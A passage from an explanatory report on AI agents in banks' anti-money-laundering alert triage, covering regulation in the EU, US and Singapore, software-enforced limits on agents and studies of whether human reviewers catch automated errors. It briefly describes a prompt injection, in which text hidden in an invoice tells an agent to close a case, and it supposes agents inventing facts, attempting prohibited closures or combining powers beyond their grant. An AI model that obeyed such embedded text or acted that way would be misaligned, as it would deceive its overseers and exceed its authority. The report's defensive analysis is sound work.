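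The regulation solves this by having each bank screen its own customers, instead of each instant euro payment, against the EU lists of people and organisations whose assets are frozen or to whom nobody may make funds available. Article 5d, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 5d Screening of PSUs by PSPs that offer instant credit transfers* (2024), requires them to do this at least once every calendar day and immediately after any new or amended listing takes effect.

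This gives people back the time to decide. When a customer's name resembles a listed one, an analyst can examine the match before the next payment is due. The bank also knows its own customer's date of birth and address, which is more than it usually knows about a stranger at another bank. But each bank now depends on the other having checked its customers properly, and a listed person hidden behind a company may still get through both checks.

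The change does not affect other kinds of EU sanctions, sanctions imposed by other authorities, or banks' duties against money laundering. The importer's payment to Turkey would still go through ordinary screening because the instant payment rules cover only transfers within the EU.

Fraud checks are harder to move to another time of day, because a thief may take over an account a minute before making the payment. The regulation relies partly on customers to limit fraud. They can ask their bank to set a maximum amount for instant payments, per day or per payment, and can change it before placing an order. Before a customer authorises a transfer, the bank must also check that the recipient's name matches the account and warn of a mismatch. To catch fraud that these measures don't stop, the bank depends on the cut-offs it chose in advance.

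### The United States

American supervisors have moved towards this position, although they have left a large gap in their guidance on the newest systems. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2), on how banks should manage the risk that a model is wrong or misused. It replaced the general guidance of 2011, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models.

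Much of SR 26-2 reads like advice on setting approval limits. It says banks should be clear about a model's purpose and reconsider the model before using it for something else, so a model built to rank alerts would need fresh analysis before it could close them. Banks should also compare a model's output with actual outcomes and keep checking as customers and products change. The people who challenge a model should have the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. A bank that has to use a model before it has finished validating it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

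However, the guidance applies to statistical models and not to the other two kinds of software in the alert process. It excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, such as a rule somebody chose by judgement, but may cover a rule whose threshold a bank derived statistically. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to work out suitable controls through their general risk management.

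For a bank that uses all three together, the guidance oddly covers the scoring model that puts an alert in the lowest band but not the AI agent that reads the file and closes it. The OCC, which regulates national banks, reports in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask the industry for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Until that request leads to guidance on agents, a sensible bank would voluntarily apply the same tests to them.

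The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies say that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". They may still act if poor control of a model leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

On 10 April, FinCEN (2026) published a proposal that it says would "fundamentally reform" the anti-money-laundering programmes it requires of banks, casinos, insurers and other firms. Firms would have to direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones. Examiners and auditors would have to avoid replacing a firm's reasonable judgement of its risks with their own, as Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance* explains. FinCEN also accepts that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to The National Law Review's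 *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*.

All of this would help a bank defend automatic closure of its weakest alerts, as would the treatment of new technology. Jones Day's *Modernizing AML/CFT* (2026) notes that the authorities would count the use of tools such as AI in a bank's favour when deciding whether to take action, but warns that this is not a safe harbour.

The proposal also separates how a firm designs its programme from how it carries it out. For banks with a properly designed programme, only "significant or systemic" failures to carry it out would normally lead to enforcement or serious supervisory action. This protects a bank whose analyst closes the wrong file, but it may offer much less protection to one that sets an approval limit badly, because that mistake affects every alert below the limit and is systemic almost by definition. Supporters of automatic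 approval should welcome this, since it puts the legal risk on setting the limit, which is the decision people are supposed to make.

None of it is law yet. Comments closed on 9 June 2026, and on 26 October Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the rules as proposed. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking regulators in April, published a matching proposal in July. If FinCEN adopts its rule unchanged, the rule will take effect 12 months after the final version appears, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program*. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) describes a separate FinCEN proposal, made in November, on identifying the owners of company customers, but that proposal does not settle how banks may handle alerts.

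Firms can drop some documentation and review without a new rule. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified that existing law does not require firms to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. If a firm chooses to document the decision, a short statement will usually do. Firms also need not carry out a separate review of a customer after filing a report, provided their ordinary monitoring is reasonably designed to pick up further suspicious activity.

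Banks had been writing much more than this because they feared their decisions would be questioned later. Enforcement lawyers sometimes challenged decisions not to report if the file did not justify them exhaustively, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. Where a person has to do the writing, requiring less of it saves real work.

A bank that closes alerts automatically still has good reason to keep records. It costs almost nothing for software to store the score, the facts it used and the version of the limit, and without these records the bank cannot find out later which alerts a bad limit affected. European firms must record their assessments in any case, under Article 77 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation.

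### What banks say they have achieved

Starling, a British online bank, has deployed an AI agent that goes further than most publicly described systems. The Paypers reports that the agent investigates an alert from the monitoring system, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Starling built it into its core banking system, so the agent can read a customer's past behaviour and transaction details without waiting for another system to supply them.

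The 17-second figure is the bank's claim about speed. Starling has not disclosed how far people review the agent's decisions, how many alerts the agent handles, how many of those are false positives or how long investigations took before the bank introduced it. "Issues a decision" could mean that the agent closes alerts alone or that an analyst confirms each closure afterwards, which are different positions in this debate. Speed matters to the rule for automatic closure only through the cost of a review, and a wrong closure does the same harm however quickly it is made. Starling has particular reason to publish its error rates, because the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, fined it £29 million in 2024 over its financial crime controls.

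The consulting firm McKinsey has published more figures, but they are hard to check. It projects that AI agents could reduce the human effort in transaction monitoring investigations by 30–50%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, which carries a news agency's account of the firm's report. McKinsey also says it has seen banks reduce human processing time by more than 40%, but the account does not name the banks or explain how the time was measured. McKinsey advises banks on this kind of project, so it has an interest in reporting good results.

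McKinsey also found agents' reports more complete than analysts' when it compared both with predefined checklists. A complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion, so this is evidence about paperwork more than about detection. To maintain quality, McKinsey estimates that 30–50% of the agents in such a system may have to check and trace what the others do.

McKinsey's savings are hard to use as an argument for automatic closure, because in its account people still make the final decisions. Suppose the invented bank achieved the 40% saving on ordinary alerts, which is a generous assumption because the figure is about investigations. It would save 1,333 of its 3,333 hours a month, the same number it would save by letting software close the lowest band, and an analyst would still decide every case. The cost of a review would fall from $25 to $15. If analysts caught as many mistakes as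 before, the limit for automatic closure would drop to 0.000375, and the lowest band, at 0.0005, would no longer qualify.

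## The case for limits enforced by software

The first two positions depend on people following instructions. A bank tells its analysts to read each file before they confirm a closure, or tells its staff to use the software only for alerts it is allowed to close. Supporters of the third position want the bank to build systems that make forbidden actions impossible, even if nobody is paying attention.

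Part of the case for limits enforced by software comes from *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them. He also argued that such policies make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can answer complaints about an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. A bank with a poor model for closing alerts could do the same by adding an analyst to confirm the closures instead of fixing the model.

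Green wants the scrutiny to come before deployment. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then review the justification. A bank cannot publish the details of its monitoring without helping criminals, so its board and its supervisor would have to review the justification instead.

Green does not propose software limits. Their supporters add them because a justification is also only a document, and something has to hold the system to it once the work begins. Banks already limit their own staff this way. If a junior clerk tries to release a payment above her limit, the payment system blocks it. An AI agent works much faster than a clerk, and its instructions are usually text that the language model processes alongside the customer's invoices. The model may misinterpret those instructions or give them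 too little weight.

### Limits on what an agent can do

The basic control is a list of permitted actions. An agent that handles alerts might need to read files, analyse transactions, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome, but not to close alerts or file reports. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, an access system outside the model checks the list and blocks any action that is not on it. The bank can also give the agent no tool for closing alerts. Either way, the agent cannot close an alert, even if it recommends closure with high confidence. However, the list does not improve the agent's recommendations.

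Read-only access lets an agent look at a customer's file but not change it, so the agent cannot lower a risk rating. The bank can also limit access to one case, so that an agent working on the furniture importer's alert cannot open other customers' accounts. An agent that can send messages could still reveal a suspicion that the bank must conceal, so the bank has to block outside communication as well.

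If the bank wants automatic closure, it can let the agent propose closures and give a small conventional program the sole power to carry them out. The agent writes a request with the alert number, the proposed outcome and the evidence. The program checks the request and either closes the alert or sends it to a person. If a launderer hides text in an invoice telling the agent to close the case, and the agent obeys, it can still only send a request for the program to check.

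However, the program cannot detect a bad request that meets all its conditions. Dividing the work among several agents can also create powers that the bank never meant to grant. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three agents that together can do something none of them could do alone: one retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it.

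The conditions in the closing program are fixed rules that run outside the language model. One rule might block the closure of any alert on a customer with an earlier suspicious activity report or an unresolved sanctions match. The agent's explanation cannot change the result, because the rule uses only the bank's records. Those records may be incomplete, however. If the bank took over a competitor and never transferred the competitor's old reports, the rule will miss them and allow the closure. Fixed rules also cannot catch a danger that nobody thought to describe.

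### Limits on how much it can do

An action that is harmless once can do damage if a faulty system repeats it all day. Caps on value keep large cases away from the software, and caps on the number and rate of actions limit the damage a fault can do before anyone notices it.

The invented bank from the previous section lets its software close the lowest band of 4,000 alerts a month, or about 200 per working day. If a faulty update made the software treat every alert as belonging to that band, then without a cap it would close all of the roughly 500 alerts that arrive each day, including 25 suspicious ones. A cap of 250 closures a day would stop it after it had closed about 12 of the suspicious alerts. But the cap would not help if the software closed its usual 200 alerts and chose the wrong ones.

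The bank can also suspend the system automatically when its closure rate drifts. It expects the software to close 40% of alerts. If the 500 alerts on a given day were independent of each other, the standard deviation of the daily rate would be

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. If the bank suspends the system whenever the rate is more than three standard deviations from 40%, it will tolerate anything between 33.4% and 46.6%, and chance alone will cause a suspension about once in 370 working days. Over a month of 10,000 alerts, the standard deviation falls to about 0.5 points and the tolerated range narrows to between 38.5% and 41.5%.

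The faulty update would break these limits on the first day. However, the gang in the previous section would go unnoticed, because its 100 suspicious alerts a month in the lowest band would raise the monthly rate only to 40.6% (4,100 out of 10,100). Real alerts also come in clusters, for instance after the bank changes a monitoring rule, so the range would have to be even wider. Automatic suspension is therefore good at detecting a broken system but poor at detecting one that criminals have learned to deceive.

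### Changes, records and stopping

An approval limit gives little protection if someone can quietly change it. Software can enforce the kind of sign-off that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires. It can refuse to load a new threshold unless the file contains the test results and two electronic signatures, one from someone independent. Version control also keeps every earlier threshold, so a bank can see which one applied on a given day and restore it.

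The same procedure should cover changes to the model, its instructions and its tools. Hsu and colleagues warn that an agent's risk changes when its model is replaced or its account gains new permissions, and that the agent can outgrow its limits without the bank deciding that it should. But a signature only shows who approved a change, and a busy manager may approve a new threshold with as little scrutiny as a tired analyst gives to confirming a closure.

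The bank also needs a record that nobody can secretly rewrite. A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code that depends on both the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ is its fingerprint and H is a function whose result changes completely if a single character of its input changes. If someone edits entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one that went into entry 51. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the bank should regularly give the latest one to an outsider such as its auditor.

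A log cannot prevent a wrong closure or guarantee that the reasons an agent recorded are the ones that produced its recommendation.

Finally, the bank must be able to stop the system and carry on without it. The stop control should cancel the agent's login from outside, so that it works even if the agent does not respond. While the agent is stopped, alerts can stay open, but instant payments cannot wait, so the bank must decide in advance whether to release or refuse them.

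At the hypothetical bank, stopping automatic closure would send 4,000 alerts a month back to analysts. If the bank has dismissed the people who used to review them, a backlog will build within days and managers will hesitate to stop automatic closure. To test the manual fallback properly, the bank would have staff work without the system for a day and measure how far they fall behind.

### A specification for an alert-triage agent

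Hsu and colleagues propose that banks record all this for each agent in an Agent Reliability Profile. Hsu formerly led the OCC, the American regulator of national banks, and the proposal comes from MLCommons, a non-profit organisation. A Profile describes how much the agent does alone, which cases it handles, which actions it may take and which controls apply to it, and includes the evidence for each. The catalogue of possible controls has 55 entries.

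One of their examples is an agent that triages alerts at autonomy tier T2. The scale runs from T0, where a tool can only read or suggest, to T4, where a system acts without anyone approving the action at the time, as card-fraud software does. At T2, the agent works through the whole alert and recommends an outcome with reasons, but an analyst must approve the recommendation before anything happens to the case.

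An agent that closed alerts on its own would be in a higher tier. Hsu and colleagues' example of T3 is an agent that monitors for market abuse, closes low-scoring alerts and escalates any with an unknown pattern. Their triage agent therefore uses software to enforce the first position, that a person decides each case.

The triage agent handles alerts on retail customers only for structuring, in which a customer splits deposits to stay under a reporting threshold, and for money that moves rapidly through an account. The specification excludes trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion and complex networks of shell companies. This division is sensible because the account history shows much of what an investigator needs to know about structuring, while investigating the excluded crimes often requires shipping documents or ownership records from elsewhere.

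The Profile has one list of permitted actions and another of prohibited ones. Compared with the paper's general classification of actions by how hard they are to undo, the two lists leave gaps:

| Action | How hard to undo | Status for the triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read and analyse case data | Nothing to undo | Permitted |
| Draft a narrative, recommend an outcome | Fully reversible | Permitted |
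| Write case notes | Reversible | On neither list |
| Close a case | Semi-reversible | Prohibited |
| Freeze an account | Partially reversible | Prohibited |
| Notify a customer | Hard to reverse | Prohibited |
| Move money | Irreversible | On neither list |
| File a suspicious activity report | Irreversible, with legal effect | Prohibited |
| Create another agent | Adds to the agent's powers | On neither list |

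The bank surely does not want the agent to move money, but the agent could still do so if the software blocks only what the second list prohibits. The software should therefore refuse everything that the first list does not permit. This matches Hsu and colleagues' test, in which the claim about actions fails if the agent's access allows any class of action outside the permitted set.

The agent must also meet minimum standards, and good results elsewhere cannot make up for failing one. It must not attempt a prohibited closure, filing or customer contact, and an attempt counts as a failure even if the software blocks it. This is strict but reasonable, since the block might be missing after the next update. The agent must also not invent facts in a narrative, must handle customer data properly and must recognise often enough when a case falls outside its scope, although the example sets no figure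 for this last standard.

It is hard to verify that an agent follows the ban on invented facts. If it invents nothing in 300 test cases, the true share of cases with invented facts could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a bank that gives the agent 4,000 alerts a month would get about 40 narratives containing invented facts each month.

A Profile for this agent is valid for one month, or until a material change to the model, tools, case types or controls. The evidence behind it can come from the bank's documents, the bank's tests or an independent assessor's tests. The tests matter because documents can be wrong about the software. In one example from the paper, an agent has read-only access under the policy, but its login allows it to write.

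All of this is still a proposal in a working draft. Hsu and colleagues describe compiling Profiles for real agents as the next step, so there is no evidence yet that an agent with a Profile makes fewer mistakes. The T2 tier also depends on how analysts behave. If the approval records show that they accept recommendations by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would move the agent to T3, regardless of its settings.

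### Rules before agents

Axelsen and colleagues came closer to a working design with their prototype for a Danish start-up, described earlier. They built it in four rounds over eight weeks and concluded that fixed checks belong "upstream in rule logic". Rules first score the transactions and raise alerts. One agent then investigates, and another prepares the report. Each agent has its own role, permissions and thresholds, and passes exceptions to another agent or a person. The software logs every action and handover with the reasons.

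When the rules run before the language model, a transaction that breaks one is recorded before the model can generate a justification for it. If the model ran first and selected which facts to pass on, the rules could check only those facts.

The design includes a learning loop that adjusts the mix of rules and algorithms to balance missed cases against false positives. This fits badly with software limits because the system changes its own limits unless someone approves each adjustment. A bank could keep the loop but let it only propose new thresholds, which would then go through version control like any others.

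The designers had difficulty setting the thresholds. When they applied a general level of risk tolerance, the prototype escalated few cases, and they expect to keep discussing the right level with regulators. Few of the cases may have deserved escalation, or the threshold may have been too lenient. The architecture would work equally smoothly either way. The evaluation does not settle which explanation is right, because Axelsen and colleagues assessed how the system was organised rather than how accurate its rules were, and no regulator had formally accepted the system.

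### Singapore's checkpoint for agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with banks and technology firms on 3 July 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes SAFR as a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a proposed action comes with a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The software first checks that the agent is on the institution's register. It then retrieves the relevant controls from a rulebook, which the institution compiles from its own policies, legal requirements, product rules and customers' instructions. A "disposition engine" compares the action with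 the controls and chooses one of four outcomes: deny the action, escalate it, execute it automatically, or observe it, which presumably means letting it proceed while monitoring it. A tamper-evident log records every decision.

A person becomes involved when the engine escalates a case. SAFR supplies the escalation mechanism, but each bank writes the rules that trigger it, so two banks could both follow SAFR and escalate very different cases.

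The record of the proposed action is a possible weak point. If the agent writes it and leaves out a relevant fact, the engine may approve an action it would otherwise have rejected. Controls that look up the bank's own data are less vulnerable to this problem.

According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is meant for agents that can initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications, not for those that only make recommendations for people to review. The triage agent that Hsu and colleagues specify would mostly fall outside this scope, but a version that could close alerts would fit. Rajah & Tann Asia reports that institutions have applied SAFR to routine treasury payments and to document review in wealth management, but its summary gives no error rates.

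SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS did not commit itself when asked whether SAFR could become mandatory. MAS has since released an open-source version for firms to experiment with.

MAS's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, which it issued on 7 October 2026, do set supervisory expectations. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, as Digital Policy Alert notes. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management from 7 October 2027 and those on controls and staff capability by 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). (The Straits Times gives the second date as 8 October.)

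The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) describes what this involves. Each institution should keep an inventory of its AI systems, their approved uses and the people accountable for them. When it assesses risk, it should consider how much autonomy a system has and what would happen if the system performed badly. By the second date, it should be able to test and monitor its systems rigorously and keep them under strict human control. It also remains accountable for AI that a supplier built or runs. The Business Times adds that an institution should consider limiting, suspending or replacing a supplier's system if it cannot reduce the system's risk to an acceptable level.

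The guidelines let institutions decide how to meet these expectations, and MAS plans to consult them in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. A bank in Singapore could therefore try to meet the expectations with human review and written procedures. However, two days after MAS issued the guidelines, its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said in a speech that institutions "must be able to ensure" that agents stay within users' instructions, institutional policies and risk limits (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*). A written policy alone probably could not ensure this for an agent that acts in milliseconds.

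### An alert that becomes a sanctions case

Suppose a retail customer of an American bank sells used cars and deposits $9,400 in cash on each of six days in two weeks. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so the monitoring system raises an alert for structuring. The alert is within the triage agent's authorised scope, and the software gives the agent read-only access to the case.

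The agent finds that the deposits, $56,400 in total, match a series of car sales, and it starts to draft a recommendation to close the alert. It then finds a transfer of $52,000 to a parts dealer in Dubai. The payment passed sanctions screening because the dealer is not on any list. But the invoice in the case file names the dealer's owner, whose name closely resembles one on the American sanctions list.

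Suppose the bank's case-management system sends every name in a case file to the screening software, regardless of the agent's assessment. A match changes the case type from structuring to sanctions, which is not on the agent's list of permitted case types, so a fixed check outside the model ends the agent's access. The software then saves the agent's draft and evidence and sends the case to a sanctions analyst.

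The agent should also have stopped on its own. Hsu and colleagues expect an agent to recognise when a case has moved outside the agent's assessed scope, and then to halt, refuse or escalate. But recognising this takes judgement, and the agent was already drafting a recommendation to close. Supporters of software limits would welcome the agent's judgement as an extra protection but would not rely on it.

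Now suppose the invoice names a front man who is on no sanctions list. The screening software finds nothing, the case type stays the same and the agent recommends closure. The one limit that still matters is that the agent cannot close the case. An analyst has to approve the closure, and may or may not ask why a used-car seller sends nearly all his takings to Dubai. If the bank had let the agent close low-scoring alerts and this one had scored low, the agent would have closed the case even though every control was working as designed.

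### Rigid limits and the people who set them

Critics object that fixed limits don't adapt to circumstances. A cap of €50,000 over 30 days flags the furniture importer because of a hotel contract, and after a few years of inflation it will flag many other honest businesses. If fixed checks sent back a quarter of the 4,000 alerts in the lowest band, analysts would have 1,000 more alerts a month to review.

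Supporters can answer that an overly tight limit wastes time but lets nothing through, and that analysts will soon complain about it. This answer does not apply to a limit that is too loose, because wrong closures prompt no complaints.

Critics point out that people also have to choose the limits. Supporters accept this, but want people to choose them before the system starts work, when there is time to test them and a second person has to sign. People must also be able to make exceptions, because no list of rules will cover every legitimate payment. A limit would be worthless if the agent could grant itself an exception, so only named staff can have the power to override it, and the log has to record each override.

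Older systems and shared platforms make the limits harder to enforce. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions with many older systems may struggle to list every tool an agent can reach, and a bank cannot restrict access it does not know about. At BNY, a large American bank, 20,000 employees are building agents on a shared platform. Central controls can cover all the agents on such a platform, but if a standard set of permissions is too broad, every agent that uses it has too much access. Hsu and colleagues therefore want the platform tested as well as the agents.

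Green's criticism of human oversight applies to software limits too. A bank can make a flawed system look acceptable by pointing to 55 controls as easily as by pointing to a human reviewer. Even if the controls show that an agent never exceeds its authority, the bank still has to justify giving it that authority, which requires evidence that the agent judges alerts well.

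## Do reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

People who want a human to decide each case assume that the human will notice the software's mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested a version of that assumption for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. They recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources, and asked each to choose between two applicants for a loan or a job 12 times. The applicants were real people who had already done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

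Some participants decided alone, and others saw an AI system's grades for each applicant. One version of the system took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which version they had and warned those with the biased one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, and participants followed the biased system as readily as the fair one. Those using the biased system favoured men, whereas those who decided alone slightly favoured women. But even when the system graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it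 is good, and say they found no automation bias.

People can therefore ignore much of a system's good advice and still absorb its bias. A bank cannot conclude that its analysts are catching the software's mistakes just because they disagree with it quite often. But choosing between two loan applicants differs from confirming that an alert is harmless, and the study did not measure what share of the system's mistakes people caught. The 13 participants who were interviewed complained that they lacked feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. This is more relevant to alerts, because an analyst who confirms a wrong closure usually hears nothing more about it either.

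### Why wrong closures are easy to miss

Suppose a system clears 10,000 alerts and is wrong about 20 of them. An analyst who confirms 3,000 closures a month will see about six wrong ones, or one in every 500. If she accepts every closure without reading it, she will be right 99.8% of the time. Even a diligent analyst can develop automation bias in these conditions, because people learn where checking is useful, and checking this system almost never turns up an error.

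Time targets further discourage reviewers from questioning the system. The analyst in the earlier example had 2 minutes and 36 seconds for each recommendation, so spending ten extra minutes on a doubtful file would use up the time for nearly four others. Disagreeing also takes longer than agreeing, even if the bank requires the same paperwork for both, because the reasons to agree are already on the screen but she has to find the reasons to disagree herself.

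When an AI agent writes those reasons, they can sound as convincing for a wrong closure as for a right one. In the furniture importer's case, an agent might write that the transfers match invoices for a hotel contract and that the supplier is on no sanctions list. Both statements would be true even if the invoices were forged. An analyst who checked them would find them accurate and might reasonably think she had done her job.

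### A trial with planted mistakes

Bono (2025) measured how often professionals catch a wrong clearance in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. The subjects were 167 security analysts, not compliance staff, but their work resembles alert triage. Employees report emails they suspect are phishing (attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or money), and analysts have to find the few malicious emails among many harmless ones.

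Each analyst judged 25 emails. One group worked without help, another saw the verdicts and reasons of an AI agent that Microsoft was developing, and a third got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent was involved. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono invented some. He labelled malicious emails as harmless and attached a justification that fitted the content. For example, he gave an email impersonating Microsoft 365 the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Every queue contained one such mistake and one harmless email that he had also falsely labelled as malicious.

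Analysts without the agent missed 17% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared, while those who saw its verdicts missed 46%. But the agent also prevented many false alarms. Analysts without it wrongly flagged 35% of the emails that it had correctly cleared, and those with it flagged 14%. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, both groups also judged it malicious about half the time. The agent's verdicts therefore did the most harm when it cleared emails, and closing an alert is the same kind of verdict.

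There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email, so the 46% is based on about 56 decisions. The analysts with the agent also saw the emails in a different order. One in 20 of the agent's clearances was wrong, which is 25 times the error rate in the example of 10,000 alerts. When mistakes are as rare as in that example, reviewers may well catch fewer than 54% of them.

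Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent has cleared, because they will probably agree with it anyway. His figures support this less well than he suggests. Suppose the agent recognises 80% of malicious emails, which is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Analysts with the agent confirmed 88% of its correct malicious verdicts, so together they would stop about 70% of malicious emails. If they also reviewed the cleared emails and caught 54% of the mistakes, they would stop

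0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.54 ≈ 0.81

or 81%. The extra review would find another 11 of every 100 malicious emails, which is hardly negligible. It might still be a poor use of time, since Bono estimates that at this level of accuracy analysts find three to five times as many malicious emails per minute if the agent closes the rest.

### What compliance staff report

The results from anti-money-laundering staff are mostly about effort. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts, and explains each alert in writing. Three full-time analysts who used it on live alerts for a month said the explanations made triage less taxing and drew their attention to warning signs they did not usually monitor. Experts from a large financial technology company evaluated an AI system's drafts of suspicious activity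 reports for *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), which reports that the drafts were 70% complete on average and saved investigators about 61% of their time.

Banks cannot use these figures to estimate what share of the system's mistakes reviewers catch. An analyst may spend less effort on a file because the explanation is good or because they are reading the file less carefully.

Evidence from policing is more encouraging. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) studied professional analysts who work out whether the same offender committed several crimes. They often checked the AI's suggestions against their traditional method of comparing offenders' behavior across crimes. That method did not depend on the AI, whereas a bank analyst who receives only an agent's summary has nothing to check it against.

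### When explanations get in the way

Research for the FCA suggests that whether explaining a system's decisions helps people find its errors depends on the type of error. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 British adults to imagine that they had applied for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. Each person judged five decisions, three of which were wrong refusals. The participants were acting as customers, so the results apply only indirectly to a bank's reviewers, who mainly need to find wrong approvals.

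One group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm. The other three saw which factors had mattered, either alone, together with details of the data, or with the exact decision rule as well. The share of decisions that people judged correctly was:

| Decision | Data list only | Factors and data | Factors, data and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal based on incorrect data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
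| Refusal that relied too much on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | 36% | 31% |

People found incorrect data easily whichever explanation they saw. But the more they knew about the algorithm's reasoning, the less often they noticed when it was bad. They were also more confident, with 76–78% feeling able to challenge a wrong decision, compared with 72% of those given the data list. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment shows that some explanations are worse than others, but not whether people do better with none.

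Belton and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who see the decision rule check whether the algorithm followed it but forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. An analyst could likewise read that an alert fell below the score limit, that the customer has no earlier reports and that the payee is not on any list, and confirm all three points without asking who owns the payee.

Other studies found that explanations had benefits. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people recognise deceptive texts but not judge whether a review was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations offered little that people couldn't work out for themselves. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports fairer results in a simulated parole exercise when people received explanations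 about the fairness of the AI's recommendations. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations, and accept that this limits how far the findings apply to real systems.

An explanation is therefore most useful if it tells the analyst something she doesn't know and could use to disagree with the system. For example, "the supplier's company is seven weeks old" is more useful than "the model gave this alert a low score." The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance takes a similar view of oversight in general. CMS's *The Mills Review* reports the review's position that having a human "in the loop" will not be enough, and that firms will have to be clear about what information reviewers receive and how they record a challenge.

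### Three approvals at Citibank

People can also approve a large mistake without an AI misleading them. In 2020, Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August, Citibank meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but also sent them the entire outstanding principal, about $894 million of its own money, according to a summary of the appeal ruling by the legal research service Midpage.

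To restructure the loan, staff had to enter the principal in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, though they meant to keep that money in the bank. According to the law firm Cadwalader, Flexcube sent any payment out as a wire transfer unless someone overrode this default. The bank used a "six-eye" procedure, in which one person enters a payment, another checks it and a third approves it. According to BTW Media, the instructions required staff to set three fields to keep the principal in the bank, but all three people believed that one was enough. The final warning on the screen did not state the total amount or indicate that the principal would leave the bank.

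Citibank noticed the next day and recovered about $385 million. In 2021 the trial court held that the remaining lenders could keep the rest. The court noted in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* that the transfers matched the debt to the penny and that apparently no mistake of this size or kind had happened before. An appeals court overturned the decision in 2022, and that December Citibank settled with all ten lenders over the disputed $500 million (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, 2020).

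The court cited how unusual the mistake was to explain why the lenders had not recognised it. This also helps to explain why the three approvers missed it. They had no reason to look for a mistake that had never happened before, and the screen did not show them the one number that would have alarmed them.

Extra reviewers catch few additional mistakes when they all share the same misunderstanding. Three reviewers who each independently caught 30% of mistakes would together miss about 34% (0.7³), compared with 70% for one reviewer. But the Citibank employees had the same wrong idea of how the software worked, so the second and third approvals added almost nothing. Analysts who all read the same agent's summary have a similar problem. A second reviewer adds more if she starts from different information, such as the original transactions.

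### The price of a higher catch rate

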